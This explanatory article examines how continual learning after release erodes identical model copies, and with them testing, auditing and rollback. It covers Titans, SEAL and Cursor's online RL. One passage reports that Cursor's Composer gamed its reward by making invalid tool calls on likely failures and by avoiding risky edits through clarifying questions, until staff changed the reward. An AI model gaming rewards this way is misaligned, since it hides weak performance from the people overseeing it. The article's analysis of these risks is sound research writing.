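# Continual learning and the loss of identical copies: testing, auditing and rolling back AI models that change after release

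## Why identical copies make AI easier to test and correct

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. How it responds to a given input depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it learns during training. In training, a program gives the network examples or tasks, scores its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, repeating this many times. Engineers can save the complete set of weights at any point in a file called a checkpoint. Two computers that load the same checkpoint run the same model.

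Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test the frozen checkpoint and then release it. The checkpoint they tested and approved is the reference checkpoint. After release it runs as many instances at once. An instance is one running deployment with its own history, such as the one that serves a single user or company. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe the standard picture, in which the same input produces the same probability distribution over outputs, regardless of who sends it or when. They call this "temporal and user invariance" and point out that current testing relies on it. Developers run benchmarks (standard sets of questions) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) on one checkpoint and assume the results hold for every user. In this picture the model changes only when somebody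 decides to change it, for example by fine-tuning (further training on narrower data).

Continual learning would disrupt this arrangement. The term covers any learning that continues after release and carries over to later use, but the main concern here is learning that changes the weights. An instance that learns this way moves away from the reference checkpoint, which is called drift. If instances learn separately, they also come to differ from one another, which is called divergence. People drift and diverge all their lives, which is one reason they are hard to study. How much AI developers would lose by letting their models do the same depends on how useful identical copies are to them now. A dispute from 2023 illustrates both the argument that they are useful and the objections to it.

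### The argument from copying

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Part of their case compares AI systems with people as research subjects. They observe that researchers can run large numbers of experiments on an AI, in many simulated environments, with and without a given intervention, and can reset its memories each time. Resetting makes the experiments "perfectly reproducible" and keeps the AI from adapting to what the experimenters do. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes this passage in order to dispute it. Pope argued along the same lines elsewhere that year but drew a more worrying conclusion, that if AI is so much easier to control than people are, whoever owns the AI gains a great deal of power.

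Researchers can test a frozen model repeatedly from the same starting state. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a warning about cheating makes people more honest. She cannot fairly test the same person with and without the warning, because the person will remember the first test. She has to use two groups, rely on random assignment to even out the differences between them, and recruit enough people to detect a small effect. A researcher with a frozen model can load the checkpoint, run the test with the warning, discard the session, then reload the checkpoint and run the test without the warning. Nothing from the first session affects the second, so any difference between the results comes from the warning, apart from chance, which repetition averages out.

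Because the checkpoint can be copied, the researcher can then load it on a thousand machines and try a thousand wordings of the warning at once. No run affects another, and the model cannot learn that the other attempts took place. Pope adds that running even the largest models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, cost a fraction of what human subjects cost, so researchers could afford to try far more.

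Finally, once somebody finds a method that works on one copy of an AI, the result applies to every copy. Pope imagines a process that costs $50 million and makes one subject perfectly controllable. Nobody would pay that for a single human being, but for an AI it would be an excellent bargain. The same is true of ordinary repairs. A developer who finds a fault in a frozen model trains it away once, then corrects every instance by replacing the old checkpoint with the new one. An employer whose staff share a bad habit must retrain them one at a time, and the training will work better for some than for others.

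Identical copies help people who look inside models as well as those who test them from outside. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, writes that one advantage of this work over brain science is that everybody can study the exact same network. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron has found it in one animal. Other laboratories cannot examine that neuron, and the discoverer soon loses access to it too, because probes come out, animals die and neurons change. Olah and his collaborators all know that neuron 4c:447 in the standard copy of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detects cars. They can record from it again years later, and it will not have changed. Olah describes a shared web of thousands of such "footholds" that new research can build on.

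Accepting all this does not require accepting the 1%. In a comment under Byrnes's post, Sam Marks listed many disagreements with Pope and Belrose, but he agreed with them about the better opportunities for research. He worried about systems much smarter than people that behave well in a laboratory and are then deployed where much of what they do is hard to monitor.

### The objection from online learning

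Byrnes works on the safety of what he calls brain-like AGI, AI with broad human-level abilities that learns roughly as a brain does. He grants that many of the essay's optimistic claims look plausible for systems trained like today's large language models (the networks behind chatbots), as do some of the pessimistic claims. But he objects that Pope and Belrose applied properties of those models to future AI in general.

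One of Byrnes's examples is the claim about reproducible experiments. A brain-like AI would learn online, meaning that its weights would keep changing as it acts. If it did anything after the experiments, even read the morning newspaper, the earlier results would become "invalid (or at least, open to question)", because the system that produced them would have changed. Byrnes specifies that the weights themselves would differ, not just the prompt or the surroundings. He adds that humans also change in this way, unlike language models.

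If an AI learned continually as a brain does, changing would be part of how it thinks. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* describes a person thinking about a hard scientific question for ten minutes. In the first five minutes, the brain learns by altering its connections. It needs what it has learned for the next five, and by the end it is permanently different. If a developer switched off this kind of learning in an AI to keep its test results valid, the AI would lose some of its ability to solve the problem.

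Belrose, speaking for herself and not for Pope, replied in the comments that the argument doesn't depend on future AI resembling a language model. Developers could still cut a system's reasoning short, make it explain itself in human language, or roll it back to a previous state. Researchers could also "include online learning in your experimentation loop" by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments and observing the results. She accepted that online learning is less stable than learning from a fixed set of past data. But instability damages capabilities as well as alignment (the match between what a system pursues and what its developers intend). In her view, a critic therefore needs a specific reason to expect that alignment would suffer much more, and in ways that nobody would notice during training and evaluation.

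Belrose's point about rolling back is sound, because a learning system's weights are still numbers in a file, and an earlier version of the file can be restored. The point about the experimentation loop is also sound, but learning changes what the experiment measures. A test of a frozen model measures the model customers will use, whereas a test that includes learning measures the combination of a starting checkpoint, a rule for updating it and a sample of experiences. Its result holds for a later instance to the extent that the instance's experiences resemble the sample. The point about instability seems weaker. Customers will complain at once if a product gets worse at its job, but they may not notice that it has become slightly more likely to mislead them. If that change comes months after release, no evaluation before release could have caught it directly. Belrose could correctly answer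 that evaluation can continue after release, but that requires ongoing work from somebody.

Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, thought Byrnes had overstated the problem. He imagined observers who had spent a year studying a man, with direct access to his thoughts and the power to reset his memory between experiments. Their models of him would still be useful when he read a new newspaper, because they would have seen him read newspapers before and would know roughly how he reacts. Even a large change of outlook leaves most of a person's behavior the same. When Sotala first grasped how much AI might transform the world, he still walked and brushed his teeth as he had before.

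Byrnes replied that he had claimed only that the old results were "open to question". They might hold up, but someone still had to check them, so the original argument had a gap. He also thought the better comparison was with how far a person's values can shift over years, rather than with the effect of a morning's news.

To explain why he expected so much learning, Byrnes asked what would happen if employers could clone an adult. He thinks the strongest demand would be for copies of a capable generalist who would work out whatever the job required, because there are too many combinations of expertise to supply a ready-made expert for each job. His example is a business that needs someone who understands rural Florida zoning laws, anti-lock brakes and hurricane preparedness. In his view, a useful AI, like a start-up founder, would never finish learning such things. He therefore dislikes plans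 in which developers test an AI in a standard way and assume that it will not change much wherever it ends up working.

Byrnes is right that a finding about a system at one time does not necessarily hold for what the system later becomes. Sotala is probably right that most findings still hold after a small change. Thought experiments about newspapers cannot show which point matters more in practice, because that depends on how much a given amount of learning changes a model.

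### Copyability and copy uniformity

Belrose and Byrnes were partly defending different things. A frozen model has two properties that don't need to be distinguished while its weights stay fixed. Copyability means that an instance can be saved, duplicated and restored exactly. Copy uniformity means that all instances run the same weights, so a finding about one holds for all.

Let θ₀ be the reference checkpoint and θᵢ(t) the weights of instance *i* at time *t*. In a frozen model, θᵢ(t) = θ₀ for every instance at all times. Copyability requires only that engineers can save θᵢ(t) and load it elsewhere. Copy uniformity requires that θᵢ(t) = θⱼ(t) for every pair of instances *i* and *j*. Drift is the gap between θᵢ(t) and θ₀, and divergence is the gap between θᵢ(t) and θⱼ(t).

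Suppose a hospital and a law firm each run an instance that began from the same checkpoint and has since learned on its own for six months. Engineers can take a snapshot of the hospital's instance, including its weights and stored memory. They can start a thousand copies of the snapshot, run controlled experiments on them and restore the original afterwards. Everything Pope says about restoring and repeating still applies. But if the engineers find that the hospital's instance gives away confidential information under pressure, they have to test the law firm's instance to know whether it does too. The law firm's instance may have had the fault from the start, developed it separately or never had it. A repair to the hospital's weights also may not work on the law firm's.

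A frozen model has both copyability and copy uniformity, while a person has neither. A model whose instances learn separately keeps copyability but loses copy uniformity. If one model instead learns from all users and the developer serves the updated version to everyone, the instances still match one another but no longer match the model the developer originally tested. Each update therefore puts earlier findings in doubt.

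Continual learning puts three practical advantages of frozen copies at risk. The most familiar is that test results transfer. A developer tests the reference checkpoint, and the result applies to every instance running it, including those that start a year later. Audits that look more closely, such as by tracing a behaviour to particular neurons, transfer in the same way. An outside auditor can examine one copy and report on all of them, and several auditors can build on one another's findings, as Olah's colleagues do. The third advantage is simple rollback, in which a developer replaces a faulty release everywhere with an earlier checkpoint whose behaviour is already known. If instances could be copied but were no longer identical, engineers could still return any one of them to an earlier state, but they would have to choose the state for that instance and decide what to do about the useful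 things it had learned since.

### Different behaviour from the same weights

Identical copies of a model can still behave differently, as anyone who has asked a chatbot the same question twice knows. The reasons matter because people could easily mistake this ordinary variation for drift, or the reverse.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and leaves a separate procedure, the decoder, to choose. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy version with a customer-service agent that has four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The scores *z* are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of option *i* is

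pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. At *T* = 1 the probabilities come to about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. If the decoder draws at random from these, more than a third of runs will begin with something other than looking up the order, and everything the agent does afterwards may differ as a result. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first option to 87%; raising it to 2 cuts it to 45%. The weights are the same throughout.

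The scores also depend on the model's context, which is all the text it receives before it answers. Many products now keep notes from earlier conversations and insert them into later ones, so two customers who type the same question into the same model may give it quite different inputs. An agent that looks things up may also receive different inputs from one run to the next, because a database or web page may have changed. Hydari and Iqbal note that running the model again in such cases does not really repeat the original call.

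Numerical effects in the machines that serve the model are harder to see. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer may evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The temperature was set to 0, which means the decoder always takes the most probable token and chance should play no part. The model still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd they split, with 992 giving Feynman's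 birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight giving it as "New York City".

When the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of the team's two versions.

These effects are mostly small. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which compared several models and types of hardware, found that they hardly affect tokens whose probability is near 0 or 1 and matter mainly between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model's choice is uncertain anyway. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) likewise reports that thousands of queries to OpenAI's service with fixed random seeds produced few divergences, clustered at a small number of positions in the text. It also mentions that identical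 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) have performed differently from one hosting company to another. Some of the companies may have used quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Strictly speaking, this changes the weights, so part of the variation may have arisen because the copies were not identical.

A shared name also does not guarantee shared weights. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may serve a new checkpoint or a fine-tuned variant under an existing model name without announcing it. A customer who sees different answers may not know whether they result from chance or a different model.

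Identical instances of a model compute the same probabilities from the same context, apart from rounding differences. If a tester finds that the model refuses a dangerous request 98 times in 100 in a given context, that rate should hold for every instance in the same context, though nobody can predict which attempts will get through. An investigator who wants to know why one instance misbehaved can copy its context and stored memory into another, match the random seed and serving conditions, and reproduce the behavior. Once the two instances have learned different weights, this procedure fails, and the investigator needs the weights the misbehaving instance had at the time.

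## How a released model's weights can change

A model can learn after release while its weights stay fixed. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the new information ends up. At the first level, it stays in the context. If a user tells a chatbot that she is vegetarian, it can use this when suggesting recipes later in that conversation, but not in the next one. At the second level, the system also writes to an outside store, such as a file of notes or a searchable collection of documents, and reads from it in later sessions. The memory features of today's chatbots work this way. At the third level, experience changes the weights. Only this level causes drift. With the other two, an engineer can restore the reference checkpoint by clearing the context and the store.

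Developers want the third level because the first two have limits. Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that a model discards what it learns in context after each use, so the operator pays for the same learning repeatedly. Lasting changes to the weights would let learning accumulate, keep a model's knowledge current without retraining from scratch, and fit the model to a particular person or company. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares today's language models to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past but cannot form new long-term memories. On long tasks, an agent (a model that works through many steps using software tools) may also produce more text in a week than its context can hold, and then it needs somewhere else to store what it has found out.

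### The update rule

Nearly all the methods that follow change weights by the same rule that trained the model in the first place:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old; d)

The loss *L* measures how badly the model did on some data *d*. Its gradient, ∇L, gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the step size η controls how far.

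A memory with a single weight *M* illustrates the rule. Given a key *k*, the memory computes *Mk*, which should equal a target value *v*. The loss is (*Mk* − *v*)². If *M* starts at 0 and the memory should return 6 for the key 2, the loss is 36 and the gradient is 2*k*(*Mk* − *v*) = −24. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−24) = 2.4. The memory now returns 4.8, and the loss has fallen to 1.44.

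Suppose the memory must then learn to return 0 for the key 1. The same calculation lowers *M* from 2.4 to 1.92, which makes the answer for the first key worse. If the two examples had come in the opposite order, the final weight would have been 2.4. Each gradient depends on the weights at the time, so two instances that learn from the same data in different orders will usually end up with different weights.

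Real models have billions of weights and far more room to store things without interference, but the dependence remains. In the test from *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learns 20 facts one at a time, so every update acts on weights that earlier updates have already changed. The researchers then ask it about all the facts learned so far, without including the facts in its prompt, and compare its answers with those the original model gives with the relevant fact in its prompt.

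The methods differ mainly in whether the loss comes from the text the model is reading, material it has written for itself, or users' reactions.

### Weights that change during a session

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to keep every earlier token available and compare each new token with all of them. This takes more computation as the text grows. A test-time training layer instead stores the text in a small network whose weights change as the model reads. Researchers often call these fast weights. The model's other weights don't change as it reads.

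For each token, the layer computes a key, a value and a query. It measures how far the memory's output for the key is from the value, as in the one-weight example, and takes a gradient step to reduce the error. It then feeds the query into the memory to retrieve relevant earlier text. In practice the layer processes tokens in chunks, because computing many gradients at once is much faster.

*Titans* (2025) refines this scheme. It uses the size of the gradient as a measure of surprise, so unexpected inputs change the memory more than inputs it already predicts well. Momentum carries part of each change over into the next steps, and weight decay gradually shrinks old contents to make room for new ones. The memory works alongside ordinary attention, which covers a limited stretch of recent text, and fixed weights, which hold knowledge about the task.

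Behrouz and colleagues compared several such designs, using models with 1.3 billion weights that they trained on 100 billion tokens. On a set of common-sense and language tests, a standard transformer averaged 53.4%, a model with test-time training layers 55.6% and Titans 56.8%. The transformer was better at exact recall. It found a number hidden in a text of 16,000 tokens 94% of the time, compared with 75% for Titans. This is to be expected, because a memory of fixed size has to compress what it reads, whereas attention keeps all of it. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation of the design, reports that missing code and several under-specified choices made the original results difficult to reproduce.

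Another method, TTT-E2E, trains the model on a long document as the model reads it. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), TTT-E2E updates parts of the language model by next-token prediction, the same objective that developers use in the main training run. The method therefore needs no separate memory task.

For testing, what happens to the fast weights after a session matters more than how they change during it. Behrouz and colleagues describe test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because what the memory has learned disappears with the context. Every instance then starts its next session from the same state, which the developer fixed during training. But the mathematics doesn't require this reset. An operator who wanted an assistant to remember last week could save the fast weights and load them again.

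### Learning at several speeds

Hope, the model design that Behrouz and colleagues built on this work, has weights that change at several different speeds. In a standard transformer, the feed-forward blocks, which hold much of what the model learned in training, never change after release. Hope replaces each one with a chain of blocks, and every block has its own schedule. A block with interval *C* follows the rule

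θ_(i+1) = θ_i − Σ η_t ∇L(θ_t; x_t) if *C* divides *i*; otherwise θ_(i+1) = θ_i

where the sum runs over roughly the last *C* tokens. A block with an interval of 512 thus collects gradients while the model reads 512 tokens, changes once, and waits for the next 512. Fast blocks adapt quickly and lose things quickly. Slow blocks adapt less but retain more, so when new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower one may still hold it. A standard transformer is the special case with one block that never updates. Hope pairs this chain with a modified version of Titans that also learns to adjust its own learning, for instance by generating the values that its memories should store.

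One experiment tested whether the extra levels help a model to keep what it has learned. The team had models learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, into English from material supplied after training. When a model using ordinary in-context learning had to learn both languages in sequence, its performance fell almost to its level without the material. Hope with three additional memory levels nearly matched in-context learning's scores on each language alone. In other tests, models had to sort text into categories that were introduced over time, including 150 kinds of customer request in one dataset and 77 kinds of banking question in another. For these tests, the team converted existing Llama models to the new design and trained them on a further 15 billion tokens. The converted models beat all the alternatives tried. In a comparison of models trained from scratch, Hope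 averaged 58.0% on the common-sense and language tests, slightly above Titans.

These results are encouraging, but they come from fixed benchmarks rather than months of use. The team also says that Hope has not solved catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge when a network learns something new. Whether Hope's changes last depends on the version. In one variant, each block returns to a learned starting state when its stretch of text ends, so the changes are temporary even though they happen at several speeds.

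Behrouz and colleagues' larger aim would be harder to reconcile with current testing practice. They want designers to stop relying on separate training and test phases and to build models that manage their knowledge continuously. A developer could still save a checkpoint of such a model at any time, but the model would have no obvious point at which it was finished and ready for approval.

### Training on text the model writes

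A model can also produce its own training material. In SEAL, the method introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a "self-edit", which consists of training data and sometimes the settings for the training run. A fixed procedure then uses the self-edit to update the model. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that modifies the system, including code that gathers new data or changes the software around the model.

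SEAL works in two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of some of its implications, called a self-edit. A program then trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, to predict each next token in the self-edit. In the outer loop, the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing the passage. The researchers try several self-edits for each passage, find the one that leads to the best answers, and train the model to write more like it. The outer loop is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, and the reward here depends on how well the updated model answers the questions.

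The team tested SEAL on passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with a Qwen model of 7 billion weights. Without the passages, the unchanged model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Adding implications that the model wrote before any reinforcement learning gave 39.7%, and adding implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. After two rounds of the outer loop, the Qwen model's own implications gave 47.0%. When the team trained on 200 passages in a single run, SEAL reached 43.8%, still ahead of the alternatives.

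A second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning that requires inferring a rule from a few examples. The model chose how to expand the set of examples, such as by rotating or reflecting them, and how long and how strongly to train on the result. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, and the team had selected puzzles that a good human-designed configuration could solve.

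SEAL is slow to train, because scoring each self-edit requires fine-tuning and testing a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Training also requires questions with known answers for every passage. An office that wanted its assistant to learn from incoming documents would rarely have these, although the researchers suggest the model could write the questions itself. When the researchers applied self-edits one after another, the model's performance on earlier passages gradually declined.

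TTRL doesn't need to be given correct answers. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes it as deriving a reward from the model's own attempts at unlabelled problems. Some methods of this kind have the model attempt a mathematics problem many times and reward the most common answer. Zweiger and colleagues object that such methods are limited by the model's ability to judge itself. If most attempts share an error, the update will reinforce it.

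All these methods can alter many weights to store a small amount of information. Sparse memory finetuning is meant to limit the change. The model contains a large table of memory slots and reads only a few of them for any given token. An update on new text changes only the slots that this text uses much more heavily than ordinary text does, and all other weights stay fixed. This is meant to preserve unrelated knowledge, which is stored in other slots. The updated model still differs from the reference checkpoint, but an engineer can list exactly which weights changed.

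### Learning from live users

The clearest deployed example is the Tab model from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI. Tab suggests a programmer's next action, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company uses programmers' responses to these suggestions to train the model. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company has plenty of responses to train on.

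They give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward by suggesting nothing whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Because it learns when to do this, it doesn't need a separate filter for bad suggestions. The actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

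To turn rewards into a weight update, Cursor uses a policy gradient. The idea is to make actions that earned a positive reward more probable and actions that earned a negative one less probable. If π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *R* is the reward, the average reward rises in the direction

E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log π(*a*|*s*)]

where E denotes an average over actions the current model has taken. Treating the negative of the reward as the loss gives the update rule above. The averaging explains why Cursor releases new versions so often. Once the weights change, the old data describe a model that no longer exists, so the company has to put the new version in front of users before it can calculate the next step properly. At the time of the post, releasing a checkpoint and collecting data from it took an hour and a half to two hours.

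The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from interrupting programmers less.

By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a larger model that writes and edits code as an agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle, which takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. In a comparison between randomly assigned groups of users, the updated model's code was 2.28% more likely to remain in the project,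 users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned two ways to raise its score without improving its work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer started making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. The company fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The rate of edits fell until staff noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

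Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users want their work done and each attempt effectively becomes a bug report. This seems right for faults that users notice and that the reward reflects. But someone watching a graph caught the drop in editing, and users may well have found each clarifying question reasonable on its own. A change that no user complains about and no graph tracks could continue through many updates.

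Even honest feedback can be hard to interpret. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) studies logs that contain a user's request, the model's response and the user's next message. That message may imply several changes, each suited to different situations, or it may give no good reason for a lasting change. A user who replies "shorter, please" to a drafted email could mean that email, all emails or everything the model writes. A correction that stays in the context affects only that conversation, but updating the weights requires deciding how widely the correction should apply.

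### Discarded or kept, shared or separate

With these methods, whether a model's copies stay identical depends on two choices. The operator can keep a change or discard it, and can update one model for everybody or update each instance on its own experience.

| | Separate updating | Shared updating |
|---|---|---|
| **Change discarded** | Test-time training layers or Titans, with the memory reset after each session | One model adapts to a batch of requests from many users, after which the operator restores the old weights |
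| **Change kept** | SEAL applied to one customer's documents, with the new weights saved for that customer | Cursor's Tab and Composer |

A system's place in the table depends on both its learning method and how the operator uses it. An operator could use SEAL to teach every user's model the same news, or could save each user's Titans memory between sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise observe that weights can change independently for different users or centrally in a single model.

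If the operator discards every change after each session, each instance returns to θ₀, and testing the reference checkpoint remains meaningful. The weights still vary within a session, so a thorough tester has to try long sessions as well as short ones. A frozen model with a long context also has to be tested at both lengths.

Shared updating keeps instances alike at any one moment, but the model still changes over time. At one checkpoint every five hours, Composer could go through about 1,750 versions in a year. Instances can also differ at the same moment, because a company that compares an old and a new checkpoint on live users is running both.

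When instances update separately and keep their changes, they no longer match one another or the reference checkpoint. Chan asks her audience to imagine that every Fortune 500 company has a model that learns about its business and updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day. In her other scenario, half the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

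Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Everyone at a company might then share a set of weights that differs from those used at other companies.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

In-context learning and stored memory are now ordinary product features. In May 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues described changing weights after deployment as still "under research", although Cursor had been doing it for months. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because theirs excludes new versions that a provider releases, and Cursor tests and releases every checkpoint. But Cursor updates the model routinely, and users' behaviour rather than a developer's plan determines what the model learns from each update. It therefore seems more accurate to call Cursor's process continual learning with a check at each step.

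Continual learning overlaps with conventional development. GitHub, which offers a similar feature for suggesting code edits, trains dozens of candidate models a month and tests each one offline, with its own staff and in experiments on users. Its developers change the data and methods in response to feedback, so users influence the model there too, but people decide what to try next. Cursor also still issues named versions, such as Composer 2.5, which it says starts from the same open-weight model as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

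Other developers can copy the approach. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source re-creation of Cursor's loop, which treats a suggestion as rejected if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds. In September 2026, Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* reported that Mind Lab, a Chinese company, had entered the field with its own model and wanted to make training models as simple as using them. Continual learning is also sold for narrower jobs. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) covers an MVTec Software feature that lets image-recognition models adapt to changing conditions in factories.

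The published evidence on general-purpose language models that keep separate, lasting changes for each user still comes mostly from research. Technical difficulty is one reason, but *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is "loss of certification", not computing time. By the time customers depend on a checkpoint, it has a benchmark report, a red-team review, integration tests and perhaps an outside approval. These all refer to one particular set of weights, so a single update puts them out of date.

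## How far updates move a model from the tested version

Some updates change a model's behaviour far more than others. Changing one weight in its ninth decimal place would alter almost no answers, while training on a few thousand badly chosen examples can change behaviour in areas the examples did not cover. To decide how much retesting an update needs, a developer has to measure how far it has moved the model from the tested version.

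### Three measures of change

The most direct measure is the distance between two sets of weights:

‖θᵢ(t) − θ₀‖ = √ Σₖ (θᵢₖ(t) − θ₀ₖ)²

where *k* runs over all the weights. This is Pythagoras's theorem with billions of dimensions instead of two. It gives the drift of instance *i*, and putting θⱼ(t) in place of θ₀ gives its divergence from instance *j*. An engineer can compute it from the two files alone, without asking the model a single question.

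But the formula treats all weights alike. If an engineer swaps two neurons in the same layer together with all their connections, the distance can be large even though the network still computes exactly the same function. A much smaller change can greatly alter the model's behavior if it affects weights that the model's refusals depend on.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible output:

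D_KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) ln [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Here π₀(y|x) is the reference checkpoint's probability of producing output *y* from input *x*, and π(y|x) is the updated model's. The result is 0 if the two distributions are the same, and it grows when the updated model gives low probability to outputs that were likely under the reference checkpoint. Testers average it over many inputs.

KL divergence can be larger for a harmless change in wording than for a dangerous change in behavior. Suppose the reference checkpoint refuses a dangerous request 98% of the time and the updated model refuses it 90% of the time, so dangerous answers become five times as common. The KL divergence is 0.98 ln(0.98/0.90) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.10), or about 0.05. Now suppose the reference checkpoint opened its replies equally often with "Sure" and "Certainly", and the updated model uses "Sure" 80% of the time. The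 divergence is then about 0.22, roughly four times as large. The result also depends on the inputs, because comparing the models only on coding questions cannot show whether their medical answers have changed.

Users care about what a model can do, such as plan several steps ahead, and what it tends to do, such as answer honestly or refuse requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues call these capabilities and propensities. Testers use benchmarks and red-teaming to estimate both. This is the slowest way to measure change, and it covers only behaviours they thought to test.

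Weight distance often doesn't predict these changes. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much skill with clothing it lost. They repeated this with different training methods and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that each measure could account for. R² was between 0.34 and 0.58 for three measures of weight change, and 0.96 for KL divergence on the digit task. In their experiments with language models, R² for KL divergence was 0.71, which is weaker but still useful.

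*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) compares six pairs of models before and after training in reasoning. How much a layer's weights changed bore almost no relation to the shift in its gradient profile, a measure of internal organisation (the median rank correlation was −0.014). This suggests that weight distance is a poor guide to changes in a model's internal organisation, but the result does not cover behaviour.

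Output probabilities can also shift without any visible change on a particular test. In the fine-tuning runs in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), the output distributions shifted, but three of the four models still refused only about 2–3% of harmful prompts. This is weak evidence of stability, because their refusal rates were already so low that they could hardly fall. The fourth model, Phi-3, saw its refusal rate rise to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training objective.

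### A toy model of drift and divergence

A simple calculation shows why drift and divergence need separate measurements. It is a toy model and does not describe any real system.

Suppose many instances start from the same checkpoint and each make 10,000 updates. Every update has a random part of size 1, which represents private experience and varies in direction between updates and between instances. Every update also has a common part of size 0.05, which always points the same way for all instances and represents a pressure that all users exert, such as a tendency to approve of agreeable answers.

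In a space with billions of dimensions, random directions are almost exactly at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem 10,000 random steps of size 1 move an instance about √10,000 = 100 units. The common steps, of size 0.05, all point the same way and add up to 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 units. Each instance therefore ends up √(500² + 100²) ≈ 510 units from the reference checkpoint. Two instances are only √(100² + 100²) ≈ 141 units from each other, because the common part cancels.

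The common part of each update is a twentieth of the size of the random part, but it eventually produces nearly all the drift from the reference checkpoint, while adding nothing to the divergence between instances. If the random part has size 1 and the common part has size *c*, then after *n* updates drift is √(n + c²n²) and divergence is √(2n). The two are equal at n = 1/c², which is 400 updates here. After 100 updates, instances are about 11 units from the reference checkpoint and 14 from one another. Beyond 400 updates, they are farther from the checkpoint than from one another, so an auditor who compared them only with one another could miss how far they had all moved in the same direction.

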